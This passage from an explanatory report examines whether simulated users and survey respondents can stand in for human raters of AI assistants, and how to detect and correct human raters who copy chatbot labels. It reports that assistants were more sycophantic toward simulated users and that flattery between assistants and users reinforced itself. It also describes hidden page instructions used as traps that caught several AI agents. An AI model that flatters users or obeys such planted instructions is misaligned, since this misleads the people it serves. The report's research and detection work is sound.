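| Naturalness (informal, brief, imperfect) | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

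The assistants' replies to users simulated by GPT-4o scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy than their replies to people, 0.85 higher for specificity and 1.25 higher for expressing opinions. Preference data from simulated conversations would therefore differ from human data in both the candidate responses and the judgments.

Flattery also developed differently in conversations with real and simulated users. In longer conversations with real people, each extra point of sycophancy in a user's message predicted 0.15 points more in the assistant's next reply, and each extra point in the assistant's reply predicted 0.06 points more in the user's next message, so flattery from one side tended to follow flattery from the other. With GPT-4o as the user, the assistant's flattery had the same association with the user's next message, but each extra point from the user predicted 0.08 points less from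 the assistant. These are correlations, and each step is small, but a developer who used simulated users to check whether an assistant and its users draw each other into flattery would probably underestimate the problem.

The experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with simple instructions. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a common but fairly naive kind of simulation, not the best available. They recommend shuffling the order of responses, starting conversations from current news and adjusting simulated users to write more like people, but none of these steps gives the model more information about a participant's tastes.

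### Simulated survey respondents

Survey researchers have tried newer models and much richer profiles. An influential early test, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024), asked ChatGPT to adopt personas with different demographic and political traits and say how they felt about various social and political groups. The averages resembled those of a real survey, but the answers varied too little, and regressions on them often gave the wrong relationship between traits and opinions.

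A simulation that lacks variety may make the members of one group too similar to each other, and it may also misjudge the differences between groups. Suppose half of a population is religious, and that 60% of religious people and 20% of the others want a spiritual reply to a message about grief. Overall, 40% want one. A simulation in which 80% of religious personas and none of the others want a spiritual reply also gives 40%. But it doubles the gap between the groups, halves the number of religious people who would rather have a secular reply, and leaves out the non-religious people who want a spiritual one.

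The Pew Research Center found something similar in September 2026, when it tested "digital twins", simulated counterparts of particular people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) finds that they estimated public opinion poorly overall and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

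Other studies find that models understate differences between groups. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) helps reconcile these results. Three leading models answered questions from ten American and Canadian surveys as members of different demographic groups. They understated or exaggerated the differences between groups depending on the topic, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Their answers were less accurate than assuming that every group gave the survey's average answer. The models also did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

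A simulation can correctly identify which group supports a policy more and still be less accurate than the overall average, because groups often differ only slightly. If 52% of one group and 48% of another support the policy, the average of 50% misses each by two points, while a simulation that exaggerates the difference to 60% and 40% misses each by eight. Leading models still had trouble representing groups in late 2026, which suggests that GPT-4o's age does not fully explain the failures in *PRISM-X*.

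The models sometimes get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Necessary for What?* (2026) describes a question about whether American ancestry is important for being truly American. Respondents of Mexican origin considered it more important than those of English origin did, but six of the eleven models predicted the opposite. A comparison method that had learned from respondents' answers reversed none of the differences, so the survey data contained the right pattern. The models probably took the wrong one from associations in their training text.

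A simulated person may also hold an unlikely combination of opinions. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares how 52 attitudes are related in 28 models and in the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion. Unlikely combinations matter for preference data if a developer uses one of a person's views to infer others. For example, someone who wants religious comfort may also dislike long answers. A simulation can get the average for each preference right but combine the preferences in the wrong people.

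Elections provide an outside check on opinion estimates. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls of 14 races typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The simulations were not far behind, but voting in American elections is among the most heavily documented kinds of opinion, and much less has been published on, for example, which of two condolence messages people prefer.

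### A preregistered test in Baltimore

A simulation can look accurate on an old survey because the model saw the results in training. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by registering their predictions in July, before anyone had answered the survey questions. They simulated each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey, which 1,161 real residents later took.

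The researchers tested whether simulation could help survey designers choose between draft questions. A designer may want to drop a question that nearly everyone answers the same way, or keep one that separates two groups. The researchers ranked the 22 questions in several ways and measured how closely the simulated ranking matched the real one. To estimate the closest match they could expect, they also split the real residents into two random halves and compared the halves' rankings.

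| Questions ranked by | Simulated and real residents | Two halves of the real residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| How much answers varied | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

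Simulating survey answers with GPT-4.1 produced some of the strongest results in favour of simulation. Two simple forecasts based on the 2025 answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19 for the average answer. For differences between city and county residents, the simulation did about as well as a second sample of people could have. Its correlation for average answers rose to 0.80 when the researchers left out ten questions that had appeared in an earlier survey, so GPT-4.1 was not relying on old results for the remaining questions.

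The same simulation gave the wrong distribution of answers for 20 of the 22 questions. In the simulation, 85% of residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% in the real survey. All the simulated residents said they never cycled. Only 4% said they knew nothing about the neighbourhood of Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. For most of the group comparisons, GPT-4.1 could predict which group would give higher answers but not how large the difference would be.

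The failure on conservatives and liberals is harder to interpret because the two groups barely differed on most of these questions, which concerned local matters such as shops and windows. Even two halves of the real sample agreed only weakly on the ranking. The test also covers only one metropolitan area, and with 22 questions, the correlation of 0.71 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90.

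Bafna and colleagues' results were better for behaviour and experiences (0.85) than for attitudes and perceptions (0.63). Preferences between responses are closer to attitudes, so 0.63 is probably the better guide for preference data.

### Interviews and trained simulators

The most favourable results for individuals come from simulations built from much more information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an experiment that simulated more than 1,000 people using transcripts of interviews with them. The simulations matched people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again. Another project, Twin-2K-500, simulated over 2,000 people using each person's answers to more than 500 questions. Its simulations matched people's answers to new questions 72% of the time, or 88% as often as people repeated their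 own answers.

Guessing common answers can make figures like these much higher. Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90% of the time. A simulation that always answers yes is right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 89% (80/90), even though it predicts no differences between people. Correlation is a stricter test because predicting the same answer for everyone does not raise the score.

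By that test, digital twins do much worse. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 preregistered studies by Peng and colleagues, in which twins built from detailed personal data had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they represented. That accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, twins still matched individuals better than simpler demographic personas did. They tended to be more accurate for educated, high-income people, and were more optimistic about technology than real people were. That optimism would be a serious flaw in a simulated rater of AI assistants.

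Some researchers train the simulator itself instead of adding to the profile. *HumanLM* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's state of mind, including beliefs, goals, values and emotions, and rewards it when the inferred state fits how the person really behaved. On the news section of its benchmark, this training raised the average score for matching people's states from 8.9 for the untrained model to 12.7. A more conventional form of reinforcement learning reached 11.3. Training the model to imitate people's responses lowered the score to 6.2, perhaps because a model can copy how people write without learning why they respond as they do.

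HumanLM's average scores ranged from 35.5 on the opinion section to 10.8 on the chat section, which probably most resembles talking with an assistant. These scores measure how well the model infers a person's state of mind, not whether it would choose the same response as that person. A fair test for preference data would repeat the *PRISM-X* comparison with a simulator like HumanLM instead of GPT-4o.

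Training also improved some results in Baltimore. When Bafna and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers from an earlier survey, the correlation between simulated and real variation in answers rose from 0.31 to about 0.44. The model still underestimated how much answers varied, and it got no better at ranking questions by their average answer.

### Which uses the results support

Simulated raters are most useful for comparing models that differ clearly. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o distinguished both trained models from the original, which people rated 4 to 6 points lower out of 100, but could not reliably distinguish two models 1.5 points apart. A developer could therefore use simulation to discard weak candidates and pay people to judge the close ones. This evidence comes from finished models that had not been trained on GPT-4o's simulated choices. Training an assistant on those choices may teach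 it to satisfy preferences that people don't share, and simulated and human rankings could then stop agreeing.

The Baltimore results support using simulation to try out survey questions before paying people to answer them. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from tests with 996 Americans, with some simulations given full interview transcripts. Prolific makes money by supplying human participants, but researchers without that interest agree. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) simulated cybersecurity staff and recommended the method for piloting surveys but not for replacing experts. Their models showed less disagreement than the real experts did, though one of the three comparisons had only six real experts.

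*Same Words, Different Judgments* suggested using a model to decide which pairs of responses need more human labels. To do this reliably, a simulation would have to predict how much answers vary, which was one of GPT-4.1's weakest results. Choosing which prompts to use requires less of the simulation, but nobody seems to have tested that.

Personalisation requires simulations that are accurate about individuals, and the evidence that they are is weak. Even after reading a participant's own conversations, GPT-4o ordered only about 61% of pairs as that person did. A perfect dataset would have the same level of agreement if 78% of its labels were replaced with coin flips. A simulation that answers as a typical member of a group also repeats the same errors, so more labels would only train the assistant to serve the stereotype more confidently. Simulations built from interviews may be more accurate,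 but a developer who has interviewed someone at length could also ask them to rate a few responses.

The case for using simulated raters to represent minorities is weaker still, because the errors are often largest for the groups that developers find hardest to recruit. Bafna and colleagues cite research by Ziems and colleagues (2026) suggesting that larger models simulate people more faithfully but improve more slowly on underrepresented opinions. They also cite evidence from Wang and colleagues (2025) that models stereotype the groups they represent and understate the differences within them. A survey of a hundred randomly chosen members of a small religious community would estimate its preferences with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. An estimate from ten thousand simulated members might be more accurate or much less accurate, and the developer would have to ask real members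 to find out.

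## Finding and correcting model influence in labels

A developer who goes back to human raters still has to check whether the raters made the judgments themselves. Chatbot use is harder to detect in a preference label than in an essay, which has hundreds of words to compare with a chatbot's style. The label is a single click, and a click on response A looks the same whether the rater read both responses or asked a chatbot.

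A rater may sincerely prefer what a model prefers, so agreement with the model doesn't prove copying. Suppose honest raters agree with a chatbot on 70% of pairs, copiers agree on all of them, and 1% of raters copy. One matching label raises the chance that a rater is a copier from 1% to 1.4%. Twenty matches in a row raise it to 93%, but only if every honest rater agrees at the same 70% rate. An honest rater who agrees with the chatbot on 95% of pairs has a 36% chance of matching it twenty times in a row.

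Occasional copying is even harder to find. A rater who copies one label in ten matches the chatbot 73% of the time instead of 70%. A difference that small exceeds the usual margin of error only after more than 900 labels.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters by comparing their labels with one another's, so it doesn't require known correct answers. Ordinary versions reward agreement, which favours people who copy the same chatbot. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to reward only the agreement that a model's labels can't explain.

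The researcher first has a chatbot label the same items and groups them by its answer, *z*. Within each group, the researcher measures how often a rater agrees with a randomly chosen peer on the same item. The researcher then subtracts how often the rater's answer on one item matches the peer's answer on a different item in the group:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same item} \mid z) - P(\text{agree on different items} \mid z)$$

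The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit, such as when two raters both usually pick the longer answer. Honest raters get a positive score if the details of each pair influence their choices in the same way. A copier gives the same answer to every item in a group, so they agree with a peer just as often on different items as on the same one.

Suppose the chatbot chose the formatted tax explanation on 100 pairs. Two honest raters each choose the plain explanation on 40 of these pairs, including 30 where they both choose it. They both choose the formatted one on 50 pairs, so they agree on 80. The table compares four kinds of rater with an honest peer.

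| Rater | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Copies half the labels | 70% | 56% | 0.14 |
| Copies every label | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score falls in proportion to the share of labels copied. A rater who copies one label in ten still scores 0.25, so the method is much better at finding heavy users than occasional ones.

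Zhang and colleagues proved two guarantees. The broader one covers any form of cheating, including blending one's own judgment with the chatbot's. It assumes that the researcher's chatbot labels account for nearly everything a copier's labels share with the right answer and with other copiers' labels. The narrower one covers raters who judge some items honestly and copy the rest. It assumes only that, beyond what the researcher's chatbot labels explain, people's own labels share more with one another than copied labels share with people's own labels or with other copied labels. The method also treats the raters as interchangeable and the items as similar.

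The researchers tested these assumptions with labels from five models. The broader assumption generally failed, because two sets of answers from the same model still had something in common after the researchers accounted for a third set. The narrower assumption held in nearly every case where the researcher and the copier used the same model. The exception was GPT-4 on preference data, where two sets of its labels had slightly more in common than two people's did.

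### Tests with simulated copiers

Real datasets don't record who used a chatbot, so Zhang and colleagues simulated raters who copied its answers. One dataset they used had 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. Another had 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts on Prolific.

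The researchers replaced up to a fifth of the raters with copiers who took every label from a model. They replaced others with raters who chose labels at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the results when the copiers used GPT-4. Each number is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen replacement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

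| Task | Simple agreement | Estimated reliability | Peer prediction, ordinary | Peer prediction, adjusted for model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment made little difference on the toxicity tasks but a large difference on preferences. The "estimated reliability" method infers each item's true label and each rater's error rate together, as Huang and colleagues do for preference data. In the worst tenth of the preference simulations, it scored 0.41 or less, meaning it usually rated cheats above the original raters. The adjusted method scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth.

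Even a score of 0.85 allows many mistakes. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of honest raters would catch about 43% of the cheats. In a pool of 1,000 raters with 100 cheats, the researcher would flag 43 cheats and 45 honest raters.

### Failures of peer prediction

The method can fail badly if raters copy a model that the researcher did not sample. Suppose two raters copy a second chatbot, which prefers the plain explanation on 30 of the 100 pairs in the example. Their labels always match on the same pair, but match only 58% of the time when they come from different pairs, so the two raters score 0.42 against each other, compared with 0.28 for two honest raters. If the pool had few such copiers, most of their peers would be honest and the advantage would shrink.

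Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several models and keeping the lowest score. This worked in a simulation where raters copied from two models, both of which the researcher had sampled. It offers less protection against raters who copy from a third model, or from a chatbot given instructions that change its judgments.

Simpler methods do better when copiers are rare or each uses a different model, because the copiers' labels then stand out from everyone else's. When the copiers used Microsoft's small Phi model on the preference data, the estimated-reliability method scored 0.97 and adjusted peer prediction scored 0.93.

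Honest people can also get low scores. A rater who sincerely shares the chatbot's taste on every pair scores zero, just as a copier does. A rater whose taste is consistent but unrelated to the other raters' also scores zero, such as the only person in the pool who wants religious comfort. Removing low scorers from a dataset about taste could therefore remove people with minority tastes along with the copiers. If the developer ties pay to the scores, these honest raters also earn less. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that such schemes may disadvantage people with little time, few resources or little experience of the task.

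### Behavioural checks

Researchers can record keystrokes to check whether someone could have typed an answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used this method in three studies with 928 Prolific participants. The researchers flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers, then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted text they could not have typed on the page. Those participants did up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so a check on quality alone would have favoured them. But keystrokes can't show where the text came from, and someone who drafts answers in a word processor leaves a similar trace.

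Keystroke data can't help detect AI use when a rater only clicks, and other signs are much weaker. Xu and Malkin tried flagging anyone who left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. This agreed with their main evidence of AI use (pasting and self-reports) for 79.9% of participants, but flagging nobody would have agreed for 76.9%.

Working speed can also be a misleading sign of AI use. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use cited unusually fast work as a sign. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, suspected AI users were slower than everyone else, with a median of ten minutes compared with six, although the difference was not statistically significant.

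Disabling copy and paste makes a chatbot less convenient to use, but raters can get around the restriction. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that those participants had disabled or altered the study's script. A rater could also give a chatbot a screenshot of both responses and then click on its choice. The restriction also hinders honest raters, who can no longer copy a doubtful claim into a search engine.

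Hidden instructions target software that reads the page's code. Rilla and colleagues tested several on nine AI agents, running each agent 40 times. An instruction hidden in a clipped part of the page caught five of the agents every time but never caught the other four. Instructions in nearly white text caught almost none. Recording paste attempts caught two of the four agents that the clipped instruction missed. A person who reads the page and consults a chatbot in another window may never trigger any of these traps.

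Some checks for AI use also flag honest participants. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* warns that hidden white text can catch people who use dark mode or assistive technology, and that simple checks on typing speed or screen focus wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Prolific has a commercial interest in this advice because it recommends its own checks instead.

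According to Prolific's *Authenticity checks*, 98.7% of the written answers its detector flagged as AI-assisted were correctly flagged, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of answers written without AI. Both figures can be true only if at least 31% of the answers in the test involved AI. If 1% did, as in the linked chat histories, more than a third of the flags would be wrong even if the detector caught every case.

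Other detectors look for patterns across a person's answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had AI agents imitate real respondents to three older surveys. The agents wrote answers of more uniform length than people did and answered more optional questions. In one survey, they typically answered ten open questions, while people answered two. A detector based on such habits identified 27.7% of the agents' surveys at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best existing detectors identified 12.0%. Its performance fell when the researchers removed half of the text questions, and these cues cannot be used to check a single rating.

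Tracking workers across studies works better in principle, because a few people account for most AI use. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms combine quality signals from many studies before deciding whom to trust. A rater who copies one label in ten is almost impossible to detect after 40 comparisons but much easier to detect after 4,000. However, Sehgal and colleagues identified their heaviest users from donated chat histories, which a platform doesn't have. In their data, AI use was not associated with how many submissions a worker made per day or with rejection by researchers, so those records would be little help. Tracking also makes mistakes more harmful, since a wrongly flagged worker could lose access to many studies instead of payment for one.

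Researchers already penalize workers on uncertain evidence. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions and 17 blocked workers. The most common signs were writing style and speed, and only five researchers had used an automated detector. Paying suspected workers but leaving the labels out of training would do less harm.

### Correcting an average with a trusted sample

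A developer who wants only an average, such as how often people prefer plain explanations, doesn't need to know which labels are wrong. In prediction-powered inference, a small set of human labels corrects a large set of model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model. *PERRY* (2025) gives the estimate as

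$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels, *f*, on a large set of *N* items. The second is the average difference between the human label, *y*, and the model's label on a smaller set of *n* items that both have judged.

Suppose models choosing between A and B favour A on 80% of 10,000 items. On a separate random sample of 500 items, models favour A on 400 and people favour it on 340. People therefore favour A less often by 60/500, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 68%.

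The variance of this estimate is the sum of two parts:

$$\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y - f)}{n}$$

The first part is tiny here, at 0.16/10,000. The second depends on both the average gap and the number of labels that differ. If people changed 60 labels from A to B and none from B to A, the gap would be −12 points and the variance of the difference would be 0.12 − 0.12², or 0.106. If they changed 90 from A to B and 30 from B to A, the gap would still be −12 points, but the variance would be 0.24 − 0.12², or 0.226. The table gives margins of two standard errors.

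| Labels used | Support for A | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 model labels | 80% | ±0.8 points |
| 500 human labels | 68% | ±4.2 points |
| Both, with 60 disagreements | 68% | ±3.0 points |
| Both, with 120 disagreements | 68% | ±4.3 points |

The model labels alone give a precise but wrong answer. With 60 disagreements, combining them with the human sample is as precise as using about 960 human labels. With 120, the combination is slightly worse than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving less weight to less useful predictions. In the last row of the table, the best weight is about 0.45, which reduces the margin to 3.8 points.

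Adding more model labels barely improves precision, because the human sample limits it. With 60 disagreements, a million model labels would reduce the margin of error only from 3.0 to 2.9 points. The sample must also be random, and its labels must actually come from humans. If a tenth of the 500 human labels were copied from the models, the measured gap would shrink to −10.8 points and the estimate would rise to 69.2%. A developer would therefore do better to supervise a few hundred judgments closely than to buy thousands from unsupervised workers.

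This method corrects averages, but a reward model learns from individual labels. A developer who knows that true support for A is 68% still can't tell which of the 8,000 labels for A should have been B. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method also works for logistic regression, the kind of calculation behind the Bradley-Terry model, so a developer could use it to estimate how much bullet points add to a response's score. But each more detailed estimate requires enough human labels. If the developer divided the 500 items equally among ten subjects, the margin of error for each subject would be about 13 points in the case with 120 disagreements.

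### When a model may replace a rater

Another option is to test whether a model is good enough to replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. For each annotator, the researcher checks on every item whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators, and counts ties for both.

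Because model labels are cheaper, the test allows the model to do slightly worse than an annotator, by a margin the researcher chooses. The model counts as beating an annotator if its disadvantage is significantly smaller than this margin, after correcting for multiple tests. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose that, out of 100 items, the annotator agrees with the other annotators better than the model does on 20, the model agrees with them better on 15, and the two tie on 65, which puts the model five points behind. Even with an allowance of ten points, the model doesn't pass against this annotator, because the standard error is about six points and the five-point gap between its disadvantage and the allowance could easily be chance. With so few items, the model would have to do about as well as the annotator to pass.

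Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This shows how often a suitable model exists, but any given model may be suitable less often.

The original test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in preference projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by significantly less than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement after the replacement must be significantly below 0.66.

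Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47.3%) with the best prompt for each. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is little evidence about another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement among people for the model to preserve.

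Both tests check whether a model reproduces what most raters have in common. When people are divided, a model that always gives the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen person more often than another person would, so it could pass because it leaves out the minority. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while fitting a smaller group poorly, and suggest running the test separately within each group. The human labels also need to be free of the model's influence, since a model will pass easily if the raters copied its answers.

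### Missing responses and shifted standards

All these methods take the candidate responses as given. Even if they recovered people's exact preferences between two secular replies to a grieving user, the labels wouldn't show whether people would have preferred a spiritual reply, because nobody was offered one.

The methods also treat people's current judgments as the standard. If chatbot use had already lowered support for the plain tax explanation, correcting the model labels against a trusted sample would produce the new, lower figure. That figure would accurately reflect what people prefer now, but it wouldn't show what they preferred before.

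Such a shift would also make copying harder to detect. As honest raters' tastes moved closer to a chatbot's, fewer of their choices would differ from its labels. Peer prediction would then have less to reward, and more of these raters would score like copiers.
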